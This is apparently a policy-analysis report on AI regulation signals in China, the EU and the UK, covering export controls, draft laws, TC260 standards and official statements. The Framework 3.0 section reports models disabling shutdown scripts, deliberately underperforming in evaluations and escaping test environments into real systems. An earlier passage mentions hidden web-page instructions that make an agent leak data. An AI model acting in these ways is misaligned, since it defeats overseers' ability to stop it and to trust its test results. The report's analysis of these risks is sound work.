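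It is also unclear whether the companies' models met the thresholds. ChinaTalk's list of Chinese models with more than two trillion parameters, from a few days earlier, included none from either company. Their models may have met the ranking test, the new ones may have been larger, or the companies may have registered as a precaution. If companies register whenever they are in doubt, the ministry will collect information on many more models than the thresholds cover.

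The largest test of the draft so far came in November. People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) reported on 21 November that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it calls the world's largest open model by parameter count. The model almost certainly has more than two trillion parameters, as its predecessor Kimi K3 did. The article celebrates the release as part of China's leadership in open source and doesn't mention registration. So the draft has not stopped Chinese companies from releasing very large models, at least during the interim period, when they need only register.

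### What the ministries haven't settled

The consultation has ended, but the ministries have not said which rankings count, how companies will apply for automatic licences, or who will qualify. They also have not defined "lightweight", the term that determines whether a company can put a version of a restricted model on foreign phones and laptops without a licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies not to rely on the label "on-device model" or treat any of the proposed concessions as exemptions that already apply.

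It is also unclear which companies count as foreign. Registration applies when control of a technology passes to a foreign entity, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) suggests that this might include foreign-owned companies inside China. If so, a sale to a foreign-owned company could need registering even if both companies are in Shanghai.

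Exports that don't get an automatic licence could face a substantial delay. Under the existing procedure for restricted technology, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the exporter first applies for permission to negotiate, which can take 30 business days. After signing a contract, it applies for the licence itself, which can take another 15. The two steps can take about nine weeks in total, not counting the negotiations, and a model can drop out of the top ten in less time.

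The proposal still appeared to be a draft in early December, but law-firm articles are poor evidence of this because their information can be older than their publication dates. The Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer article is dated 3 December and calls the announcement a consultation draft, but it describes the comment period as still open, so it was probably finished before 15 November. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's article is dated 17 November but relies on documents available by 17 October. An analyst should check the current status by looking for a new announcement on the commerce ministry's website.

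The list's two previous revisions give a rough idea of the timing. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* combines them in one English text. The ministries took almost twelve months to finalize the first, from a draft in late December 2022 to December 2023, and about six and a half months to finalize the second, from a draft in early January 2025 to July 2025. At that pace, the new list would appear between late April and early October 2027. This estimate is based on only two cases, and the ministries could move faster now that they are collecting data through registration.

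The same history shows that proposed items can drop out. The December 2022 draft had seven additions, including technology for making solar wafers. A year later the ministries adopted only four, leaving out the wafer technology. In Announcement 48 they have proposed controls on solar wafers again. If they drop the two-trillion-parameter test this time, they may well propose it again later.

### China's general AI law

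In June 2023, China's State Council included a general AI law in its legislative plan for the year. The plan listed bills that the State Council intended to submit to the legislature separately from bills that it was preparing to submit, and the AI law was on the second list. English-language commentators nevertheless often treated its inclusion as a sign that a Chinese counterpart to the EU's AI Act was close.

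The legislature's Standing Committee, however, did not schedule an AI law in the five-year plan it published that September. In May 2024 the State Council again listed an AI law among the bills in preparation. In May 2025 it removed the law and promised only to advance legislative work on the "healthy development" of AI. That wording could mean a single law, several narrower ones or changes to existing laws.

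The last of these came first, when the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. The same month, the Communist Party's leadership published its recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan. It called for better AI laws and regulations, along with policies and ethical guidelines, but did not name a general AI law. China still has no general AI law three and a half years after the first entry.

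While the official plans became vaguer, scholars wrote complete draft laws. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law in August 2023 and has revised it since. It would create a national AI regulator and a "negative list" of higher-risk AI that companies could not develop or offer without a licence. In March 2024, a group that included Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law published another draft, with extra duties for "critical AI", a category that could include large foundation models.

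Both would have been important for AGI if the legislature had adopted them, and both are easy to mistake for official drafts. CSET's English translation of the 2024 text is titled "Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Draft for Suggestions from Scholars)". An editor who shortens the title to fit a database field is likely to cut the words in brackets, which are the only part that identifies the text as a scholars' draft.

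Academics have continued to produce draft AI laws. On 16 October 2026, the day of Announcement 48, Caixin reported on a proposed AI law from Zhejiang University. A search of Chinese news for AI drafts that day would have found both a ministry document that companies had to act on immediately and a university document that they could ignore.

Deputies to the National People's Congress add to the confusion. Several, including technology company executives, have called for an AI law. The Congress has nearly 3,000 deputies, who meet in full each March. Any deputy can submit a suggestion, and a group of at least thirty can submit a bill. The Congress passes suggestions to the relevant ministries, which have to reply, and refers most deputies' bills to its committees. Very few of these bills become law in anything like their original form.

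Chinese reports on these proposals often begin 全国人大代表建议, "a deputy to the National People's Congress suggests". If a translator or headline writer drops 代表 ("deputy"), the phrase becomes "the National People's Congress suggests", and readers will think China's legislature has proposed an AI law when only one of its members has. A headline such as "China's lawmakers propose AI law" is literally true if two deputies submit suggestions, but most readers would take it to mean that the legislature had begun to act.

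Someone following this story should record scholars' drafts under their authors' names and deputies' proposals under the deputies' names. They should watch for a first reading in the Standing Committee, because the committee normally publishes the draft for public comment afterwards. Most Chinese laws then go through two more readings, so outsiders would probably have several months' warning.

### The EU's postponed deadlines

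In the EU, a proposal can change the dates of a law already in force. The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of its rules on "high-risk" AI, such as software that sorts job applications or assesses creditworthiness. Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, were to follow a year later.

Because the standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, the European Commission proposed an amendment on 19 November 2025, known as the digital omnibus on AI. The high-risk rules would start when standards and other support were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027 for most systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

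Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, disliked the uncertainty. They turned the Commission's latest possible dates into fixed ones in a provisional deal in May 2026. They formally adopted the change that summer, before the first of the old deadlines.

For more than half a year, the Act had one date in law and another in a proposal that was likely to succeed. A company that stopped preparing in November 2025 would have been right in the end, but it risked having to meet the old date if the negotiations failed. A database that replaced the old date as soon as the Commission proposed a new one would have been wrong until the summer.

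Headlines about the EU "delaying the AI Act" also misled safety researchers, because the amendment did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, including the duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission's power to enforce those duties began in August 2026 as planned. The part of the Commission's proposal most relevant to AGI would instead give the AI Office more power, by letting it supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

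### Britain's promised bill

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Few governments have made a promise so directly relevant to AGI. Labour won the election that July and repeated the aim two weeks later in the King's Speech, which sets out a new British government's programme. But the government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and the accompanying list of bills included none on AI.

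That omission was a better guide to what followed than the promise. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said legislation would come the following year. It would give legal force to the voluntary agreements under which companies let the government test their models, and make the state testing institute more independent. By June 2025 ministers had delayed the bill again, and according to The Guardian they now wanted a broader one that also covered copyright.

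The UK still has no such law, and the government doesn't appear to have published a draft. An analyst who took the manifesto literally would have been wrong about the timing. Within a year, the plan also changed from a narrow bill on frontier models to a broad one. For developers, testing by the institute is still voluntary.

Parliament's website can make it look as if more has happened. Lord Holmes, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, introduced an Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023. It passed the Lords but fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election, and he introduced it again in March 2025. Bills from individual members rarely become law without the government's support. But this one has a number, a text and an official page, so someone searching for "the UK AI bill" could easily find it and conclude that the government had kept its promise.

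## Technical standards and when they bind

A technical standard sets out requirements or test methods in enough detail for an engineer to follow. Standards bodies write standards with companies, researchers and officials, and most are voluntary. A printer manufacturer that ignored the A4 paper size would lose customers but break no law. Standards matter to regulation because laws are often vague. For example, China's generative AI measures require providers to take "effective measures" to improve their training data, and a standard can specify what counts as effective.

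### How a standard gains legal force

In China, the quickest clue to whether a standard is binding is the prefix of its number. GB marks a mandatory national standard, and the Standardization Law bans making, selling, importing or providing products or services that fail to meet one. For example, GB 45438-2025 took effect in September 2025 together with the measures on labelling AI-generated content. The measures require visible labels on certain images, and the standard requires the height of the lettering to be at least 5% of the image's shortest side.

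GB/T marks a recommended standard, and GB/Z a guidance document, which is weaker still. But a recommended standard can be almost as hard to ignore as a mandatory one if a regulator uses it to assess companies. In February 2024 TC260 published a technical document on the security assessment that a company normally has to file with the CAC before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. Under this document, the company must reject any data source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful, keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, and test the model's output with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions that it should not answer.

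A recommended national standard with the same purpose, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. A company could in principle show in some other way that its chatbot is safe, but the officials reviewing its filing will probably consult the standard.

Most of these tests are about political and other prohibited content. The 2024 document also included a warning to providers about AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but no test for these abilities.

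The European standards organisations write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A company can comply in another way, but then it has to show that its method meets those requirements. A European standard that the Commission hasn't cited gives no such presumption, so an analyst needs to check for the citation as well as the publication.

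### TC260's new working group

TC260 had published more than 400 national standards on cybersecurity and data security by April 2026 and was developing over 80 more, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026). SESEC is a project that posts a European standards expert to China. The European Commission, the European Free Trade Association and the European standards organisations fund it (SESEC, *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026*, 2026).

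Until 2026 TC260 handled AI safety mainly in a group on emerging technologies, which also covered quantum computing. On 20 March it announced a separate AI safety working group, WG9, which first met on 31 March. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists four vice-chairs, from the national cybersecurity emergency response team (CNCERT), a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. At the first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's safety evaluations.

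WG9 has 89 member organisations, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell, Siemens and Fujifilm's office equipment business. SESEC sees this as a sign of growing international engagement, but it has an interest in saying so because part of its job is to encourage European participation. Membership gives these companies early information about upcoming standards, but a membership list doesn't show how much they influence the texts.

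The first meeting covered eight proposed projects for 2026 and five standards already in development. A few days later, TC260 published its priorities for the year:

- classifying and grading the security of AI applications
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
- human-like AI services
- agent safety
- safety guardrails
- data security and personal information

Agents and guardrails are clearly relevant to frontier models. None of the six is specifically about models that deceive their evaluators or improve themselves.

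Of the Chinese committees that write AI standards, TC260 is the best place for a safety researcher to start. The industry ministry has its own committee, and the national information technology committee has an AI subcommittee, but both deal more with performance, compatibility and industrial use.

### From proposal to published standard

A Chinese national standard begins as a project proposal. For a recommended standard, the committee usually reviews the proposal and sends it to the Standardization Administration of China, which decides whether to put it on the national plan. A mandatory standard needs a sponsor in the central government, such as the CAC. After approval, a lead organisation drafts the text with the help of companies and institutes, and the draft is normally open for public comment for about two months. The drafters then revise it, experts review it, and the authorities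 approve and publish it with an effective date.

The standard on training data for generative AI took about a year to get from public draft to publication. TC260 posted the draft, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), on its website in early April 2024. The final version, GB/T 45652-2025, came out in April 2025 and took effect that November. CSET's translation lists the market regulator (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration (SAC) as the draft's authors and TC260 only as the source. Two databases could therefore reasonably attribute the same draft to different bodies.

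TC260 also publishes practice guides, which come out faster because they don't go through the national approval process. AI Safety in China reported that TC260 issued one in September 2025 on classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents. Early in 2026 an AI agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly in China, and security agencies warned about malicious plugins and about hidden instructions on web pages that could make the agent leak data. By April TC260 had a draft guide on installing, configuring, using and uninstalling it.

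A practice guide can also serve as a trial for a national standard. In March 2026, TC260's secretariat released a draft guide on home camera security as the basis for testing under a new labelling scheme. Within weeks, a working group was discussing a proposal to develop a national standard from it.

### The planned mandatory standard for agents

The Cyberspace Administration of China has proposed a mandatory standard titled Basic Requirements for the Security of Intelligent Agent Applications. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, leads the drafting. The standard would be the first of its kind in the world, according to Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, cited in a Reuters article that the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard carried in September.

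According to SESEC, the standard would apply to agents that can use tools to carry out tasks, whether they run in the cloud or on devices such as phones and computers. Manufacturers, developers and operators would all have duties, from design to maintenance. The planned provisions cover how an agent identifies itself, which system permissions and tools it can use, and what data it can collect. Others would require logs, continuous monitoring, human intervention in high-risk operations, a way to block abnormal behaviour, and an emergency shutdown.

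The last few of these make the project relevant to AGI. The planned standard covers agent applications, so a company selling a frontier model as an agent in China would have to build in a shutdown mechanism and points at which a human can intervene. At present, such a company has only the May Opinions on agents, which are not binding. SESEC's description includes no requirement that developers test the underlying model for resistance to shutdown before release, and a shutdown mechanism is much less reassuring if the model may interfere with it.

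Some participants objected to making the standard mandatory, arguing that "intelligent agent" has no clear definition, that the technology is immature, and that premature binding rules could hold back innovation. The definition problem is probably the most serious, because a mandatory standard makes noncompliant products illegal. If the term covered any chatbot that can search the web, most of the industry would have to comply. A narrow definition might let a company avoid the standard by describing its product differently. The timing objection is weaker, since drafting takes a long time and agents are already widely used.

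By late July the authorities had approved the project, according to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026). Under China's rules on national standards, the drafters of a mandatory standard normally have up to 24 months from approval to submit their text, which would put the deadline around mid-2028. They can be much quicker, as with the labelling standard, whose final version followed six months after the CAC published the draft in September 2024.

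On 29 July TC260 also published draft safety requirements for how agents interact with one another and with external tools. These are separate from the mandatory standard, but the two are easy to confuse. MLex calls the July text a "security guide" in its headline but then describes what "the standard" would do if adopted. An analyst who confused the two would wrongly report that China had already published a draft of its binding agent standard.

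Another project, in TC260's data security group, covers the data that agents process. It would require checks while the agent is running, for instance before it calls a tool or writes to its long-term memory. In some high-impact cases, such as automated operations on critical infrastructure, two people might have to verify an action. SESEC doesn't describe this one as mandatory.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

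TC260's best-known document on AI, the AI Safety Governance Framework, is a catalogue of risks, each paired with technical countermeasures and policy measures, rather than a standard. The Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and one of the CAC's technical centres helped prepare version 3.0 under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
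|---|---|---|---|
| Types of risk | Inherent in the technology; from its use | Adds wider effects on society | Same three, with separate headings for agents and robots |
| Loss of control | A possible future, last among the ethical risks | A new principle of preventing it | Also a present problem of model behaviour |
| Self-improvement | Not mentioned | A sudden "leap" in intelligence | Recursive self-improvement already visible |
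| Examples of countermeasures | Emergency controls in key sectors | Circuit breakers, one-click control | Safety checks during training; human approval of high-risk actions by agents |

In version 1.0, TC260 did much less about the risk of AI seizing control from humans than its warning suggests. A table at the end matches each risk with a countermeasure, and for uncontrollable AI it lists only that AI systems used in key sectors should have efficient emergency controls. Such controls might help a hospital or a power grid switch off a faulty system, but they would do little about a model copying itself elsewhere.

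In version 1.0, TC260 also wrote that "we should register AI systems" whose computing and reasoning capacities reach a certain threshold, and demand safety protection throughout their life cycle, including during research and development. This proposal would matter a great deal for AGI, but TC260 didn't give the threshold.

In Version 2.0, TC260 made the scenario more explicit, writing that it could not rule out AI undergoing sudden "leaps" in intelligence beyond expectations and then seeking power (translated in Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). An appendix on trustworthy AI put human control first and said that humans should keep the final decision at critical stages. The countermeasures now included circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer also said that Version 2.0 contained the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the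 risks of open weights, including the risk that criminals could more easily train malicious models. They found its remedy unsatisfying because it amounted to assessing more carefully how flaws spread from one model to another.

Version 2.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework introduced a scale that grades risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. The scale has five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025). A regulator could use it to reserve strict rules for the most dangerous systems.

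The change in version 3.0 is larger. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend in which models and algorithms learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of progress will go beyond what humans can foresee and control. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI that then helps build something better still, is central to many arguments about AGI. Neither of the earlier versions appears to have named it.

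TC260 now treats part of the loss-of-control problem as a technical risk of models themselves. Version 3.0 adds an entry for "behaviour deviating from expectations" next to hallucination. TC260 writes that, to complete a task, a model may break rules, obtain permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. Version 3.0 still lists escape from human control among the possible wider effects on society.

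A box beside this entry gives examples, which TC260 attributes to industry reports. Some models kept working after a user told them to stop, by altering or disabling the shutdown script. Some deliberately performed worse when they detected that they were being evaluated. Others broke out of a test environment and into real external systems to improve their scores. TC260 doesn't name any models, but the last example fits the July 2026 incident in which escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The committee concludes that such behaviour challenges people's ability to control and interrupt AI, and the validity of safety tests.

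This is close to how safety researchers in other countries describe the problem. An English-speaking reader who knew only version 1.0 would have a badly outdated idea of Chinese official thinking. But TC260 also lists foreign export controls as a risk to AI safety in the same document, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. It makes sense to read the passages on loss of control as part of a long list of concerns, not as the document's main purpose.

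Version 3.0 has a long appendix on managing the risks of agents. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을...*, a South Korean commentary, compares it to personnel management. Each agent gets an identity and only the permissions it needs, and a human approves its high-risk actions. When the agent is retired, the organisation revokes its credentials and cleans up any processes still running. A separate document on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026, already covers some of this. Its GB/Z prefix means it is only guidance, although the commentary calls it a standard.

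### Neither a standard nor a law

The Framework has no GB number, and compliance is voluntary. In version 3.0, for example, TC260 asks developers to validate safety during training, but the analyst Poe Zhao points out in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that this gives outside evaluators no legal right to observe the training.

Databases can be misleading about a document's date and legal status. AGORA's entry *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* lists the document as "enacted" on 1 September 2024, but TC260 released it on 9 September, and no legislature was involved.

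Companies still have reasons to read the Framework. Wen Yuheng, a law professor, told CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that it isn't mandatory but is a ruler regulators can use to measure companies. The English version of the interview, China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls the Framework a "benchmark". Wen isn't a regulator, and the remark can't give the Framework legal force, but it is a reasonable prediction of how officials will behave, because they have few other official texts on the dangers of agents.

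The Framework also helps predict standards and laws because the people who prepare it are close to those who write them. TC260 drafts the standards and the CAC drafts many of the binding measures. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a plan of the standards needed to implement the Framework. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help draft a standard on grading risks. Sheehan and Singer compare the Framework to the voluntary AI risk framework from NIST, the American standards agency, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and rules much faster.

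That expectation would be less plausible if TC260 wrote the Framework mainly for foreigners, but Sheehan and Singer think the audience is mostly domestic. The first version does cite a Chinese diplomatic initiative, and every version has come with an official English text. But TC260 released version 2.0 at a Chinese cybersecurity event, a week before the UN General Assembly, where China presented a different AI initiative. The follow-up work on standards is stronger evidence of a domestic audience, since a text meant only for diplomacy wouldn't need a drafting team.

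The Framework's record as a predictor is mixed so far. In version 1.0, TC260 called for rules on visible and hidden labels for AI-generated content, and China had binding rules a year later. But the CAC published its draft labelling measures on 14 September 2024, so readers of the Framework had only five days' notice of the draft, and officials must already have been writing it when the Framework came out.

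The proposal to register AI systems above a capability threshold has made less progress, and two years later China has no general register of this kind. The closest equivalent is October's export registration, which applies only when the technology goes abroad. In April 2026, the grading standard was still on TC260's list of priorities, and the committee hadn't updated its plan of standards to reflect version 2.0. Concordia AI suggested that an update might be among WG9's first tasks. If one appears after version 3.0, it will show whether TC260 intends to write standards on deceptive or self-improving models, or only on agents.

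Standards may be starting with agents because an inspector can check whether an agent keeps logs and stops when told to. Checking whether a model is hiding its abilities is harder, because a model that hides them successfully will pass the test. In February 2026 CAICT added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks. A binding standard on deception would need tests that work, and these are still at an early stage everywhere.

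### Europe's late standards

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. Its members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, which send experts to the working groups. When a draft is ready, the national bodies collect comments in their own countries and vote on it, a stage called the public enquiry. After revising the text, they normally hold a final vote, in which larger countries have more weight. CEN and CENELEC then publish the standard, and the Commission decides whether to cite it.

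In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, with a deadline of April 2025. None was ready by then. The first major draft, on quality management, reached public enquiry only on 30 October 2025. Experts had to reach consensus on subjects that standards bodies had little experience with, such as risks to fundamental rights. Most of them do this work alongside other jobs.

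That October, CEN and CENELEC took the unusual steps of letting the committee skip the final vote on drafts that did well at the enquiry stage and letting small groups finish the most delayed texts. They aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026. The EU has since moved the deadline for most high-risk AI to December 2027, so companies should have some time to adapt.

These delays matter less for AGI than the headlines suggest, because the ten subjects concern the Act's rules for high-risk systems, and a frontier model would come under those rules only as part of such a system. The separate duties for models with systemic risk have no harmonised standard, and the Act lets providers rely on the Code of Practice until one exists. A request from the Commission for a standard on systemic risk would therefore be important, as the first step towards replacing the Code with a text that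 companies, national standards bodies and the Commission had all helped shape.

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international committee for AI standards, was founded in 2017 and brings together national bodies from around the world, including China's and America's. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage its use of AI. International standards aren't binding by themselves, but countries can adopt them as national standards, and the European committee, JTC 21, has adopted several. JTC 21 decided to write its own quality management standard because ISO/IEC 42001 deals mainly with risks to the organisation, while the AI Act is about risks to people. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 therefore can't assume that it complies with EU law.

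### Who can read the drafts

Chinese draft standards are often easier to obtain than European ones. At the comment stage, TC260 posts the full Chinese text of its drafts on its website for free. The state standards website also shows the full text of mandatory standards for free. Before the comment stage, drafts circulate among the committee's members, and outsiders depend on people who attended the meetings. Much of what English readers know about the mandatory agent standard comes from SESEC, which attended the meetings in Zhuhai.

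In Europe, only experts appointed by a national body or a recognised partner organisation can access JTC 21's working drafts, and copyright rules prevent them from sharing the texts. During the public enquiry, some national bodies let anyone read and comment on a draft online, while others sell it. Finished standards usually cost money too. In March 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The case concerned finished standards, so the ruling doesn't give the public access to drafts.

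A safety researcher can take part in drafting European standards by joining a national committee. Researchers in the UK can do this through the British Standards Institution, which is still a full member of CEN and CENELEC despite Brexit. Participants have to accept confidentiality, which limits what they can publish. A tracker that relies on public documents will therefore probably be unable to cover the content of a European standard until the enquiry stage, when most of the major choices have been made.

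### Are standards the best early sign of regulation?

The case for watching standards is that they contain details that laws lack. Drafting them also takes time and money, and companies wouldn't send engineers to dozens of meetings if they expected nothing to come of it. In China, the body that writes the standards works closely with the main regulator.

But most standards never bind anyone. SESEC identified only two mandatory projects among those before WG9 at its first meeting. TC260 has published hundreds of standards, so someone who treated every new project as a sign of coming regulation would usually be wrong.

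The order of events also counts against the claim. The CAC issued its generative AI measures in July 2023, and TC260's assessment document followed seven months later. The draft labelling measures and the draft standard came out on the same day. The measures for human-like AI services took effect in July 2026, but SESEC reports that WG9's leaders expect approval to publish the accompanying mandatory standard only in April 2027. Agents are the only case in which a mandatory standard was started before binding measures on the same subject. Four cases are few, but they suggest that a Chinese standard is usually a better guide to what a rule will require in practice than to whether there will be a rule.

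A standards project deserves close attention if it is mandatory, if the CAC proposed it, or if an existing law depends on it. The agent standard meets the first two conditions. A recommended standard becomes important when regulators start using it in their assessments. The first sign of this may be law firms' advice on how to file a service. The Framework is the only one of these texts that covers self-improvement and deception in any depth, and TC260 has not yet announced a standard on either, so it is too early to forecast a binding Chinese rule on them.

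## Who speaks for a government

In a headline, "Beijing" can mean China's leader, a ministry, a newspaper or a professor. These sources differ in authority, which is the degree to which a statement commits the state or helps predict what the state will do. A statement commits the state if officials would have to carry it out or openly back down. Without committing the state, a statement can still help predict its behavior if it makes some action more likely.

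A statement can have authority without legal force. Chinese ministries write their policies to fit Xi Jinping's speeches, though no regulator can fine a company for ignoring one. Authority also has little to do with being right. A professor may understand deceptive models far better than any minister and still be a poor guide to what the government will do.

### An order for Chinese speakers

The table runs from the most authoritative speakers to the least.

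| Speaker | Example | What an analyst can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's speech | Xi, July 2026, on keeping AI under human control | The line that officials will repeat, seldom with a rule or a date |
| Politburo readout | Study session on AI, April 2025 | The leadership's priorities, in summary |
| Ministry | Commerce ministry's answers on export controls, October 2026 | What the ministry intends to do with its own powers |
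| Regulator's official | Wang Lihong of the CAC, September 2026, on models escaping test environments | What the regulator is working on |
| State think tank | CAICT's safety benchmark | Methods that officials may adopt |
| Adviser's proposal | Zhu Song-Chun's plan for a national AGI project | What the adviser wants from the state |
| State-media editorial | Global Times, September 2026, on American calls for a slowdown | How editors want readers to see an event |
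| Academic | Scholars' drafts of an AI law | Which ideas are in circulation |

A leader's speech ranks only slightly above a Politburo readout, since the readout mostly summarises what Xi told the meeting. The speech ranks higher because the authorities usually publish it in his own words.

The order works best when two people are talking about the same subject. Otherwise, it matters more whether the speaker's office controls the subject. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times. Sun is a senior official, but diplomats don't write China's domestic laws, and the State Council had dropped the general AI law from its legislative plan the year before. A line about AI in the next plan would be much better evidence.

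The same caution applies to ministers. Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that the state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay in September naming six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime. Chen also warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. His ministry is an intelligence agency and doesn't license AI models, so the essay is better evidence about security policy than about the next rule for developers.

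A more junior official can be more informative. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, urged particular vigilance about frontier models that get out of test environments and attack real systems. The remark appears in the Singapore broadcaster CNA's version of Reuters' article on loss of control. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of TC260's safety Framework described the same behaviour. Wang's remark didn't commit the CAC to anything, but someone who noticed it would have had a good idea of what the Framework would cover.

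Repetition can make the evidence seem stronger than it is. The April 2025 readout called for better laws, policies, norms for applications and ethical rules to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. Xi used almost the same list in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), his July speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and a foreign ministry spokesperson used it again in September. The repetition shows that the official line is settled, but an analyst who took the three statements as separate signs that new AI laws were coming would be counting the same sign three times.

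### The Politburo session of April 2025

The Politburo, the roughly two dozen people who lead the Communist Party, holds a "collective study session" about every six weeks. An outside expert lectures on one subject, and Xi then gives a speech. The session of 25 April 2025 was the second on AI, after one in October 2018. Outsiders have only Xinhua's official summary, not a transcript. CSET translated the summary as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

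An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk explains that party staff choose the expert for each of these meetings and work on the lecture with them, sometimes through three rehearsals. One professor said that preparing for a 2013 session took more than three months. The sessions usually spread a view that the leader already holds, so they are a poor place to look for new policy. But some lead to action later. In 2021, the industry ministry quoted Xi's remarks from a 2019 session in its guidance on blockchain.

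At the 2025 session, Xi told the Politburo that China should be self-reliant in AI and "strongly oriented toward applications". He wanted breakthroughs in basic theory and a domestic supply of advanced chips and foundational software. He also said AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies.

Specialists disagreed about what the warning meant for regulation. In DigiChina's forum *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, Singer, the Carnegie researcher, called it Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far and expected regulation to follow soon. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI also thought the language was new, but they doubted it would speed anything up much, because the standards bodies already had detailed plans.

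Wagner and Zhou were closer to what happened. Xi had asked officials to write AI laws faster, but the general AI law came off the State Council's list the following month. The Cybersecurity Law's new AI article echoes what was said at the session about risk monitoring, but it adds no duties for developers. So even a statement from the top leader is a much better guide to which subjects officials will work on than to the form or strictness of a rule.

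### A national project like the atomic bomb

Zhu Song-Chun is a computer scientist at Peking University who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. He proposed that China treat AGI as a modern "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the Mao-era programme that gave the country nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite. ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’* quotes him as saying AGI's influence is equivalent to that of the "atomic bomb" in information technology. Someone reading this in English could easily mistake his proposal for a state plan.

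Zhu made the proposal as a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body that meets each March alongside the legislature and can't pass laws. Its members submit thousands of proposals a year. ChinaTalk's roundup includes several others from the same week. Zhou Hongyi, founder of a cybersecurity company, wanted a Chinese equivalent of the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI. Lian Yuming, a legal expert, said people needn't worry about AI replacing them. A writer could make China look obsessed with AGI or relaxed about it by choosing which of these proposals to quote.

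Zhu spoke in March 2023, at the opening of the conference's 14th National Committee, and described ChatGPT as having emerged recently. An analyst who misdated his proposal to 2025 would place it beside the Politburo session and might see a coordinated push.

An adviser's proposal is a request, so it suggests the state isn't yet doing what the adviser wants. Zhu said he hoped to draw the country's attention to a widening gap with the United States. He also stood to benefit, since a national AGI programme would probably fund institutes like his.

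Zhu also had in mind something different from what most American readers would assume. In an interview summarised in Yuan's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he urged China not to follow the American focus on large language models, which need vast amounts of data and computing power. He preferred to explore several routes, including modelling human cognition and learning from small amounts of data. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* reports that he said most company people who talk about AGI use the term to raise money. His own example of an AGI agent is Tong Tong, a simulated child who began by playing with toys in a small room and now runs errands in a virtual town. If the government had adopted his plan in full, it might have funded something quite different from larger chatbots.

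### An expert on the regulator's website

It is harder to tell whether the expert commentary on the CAC's website represents the government's view. The commentary linked "preventing loss of control" to threats to human survival, and it went further than the Framework it discussed by referring to the possibility of "AI breaking loose".

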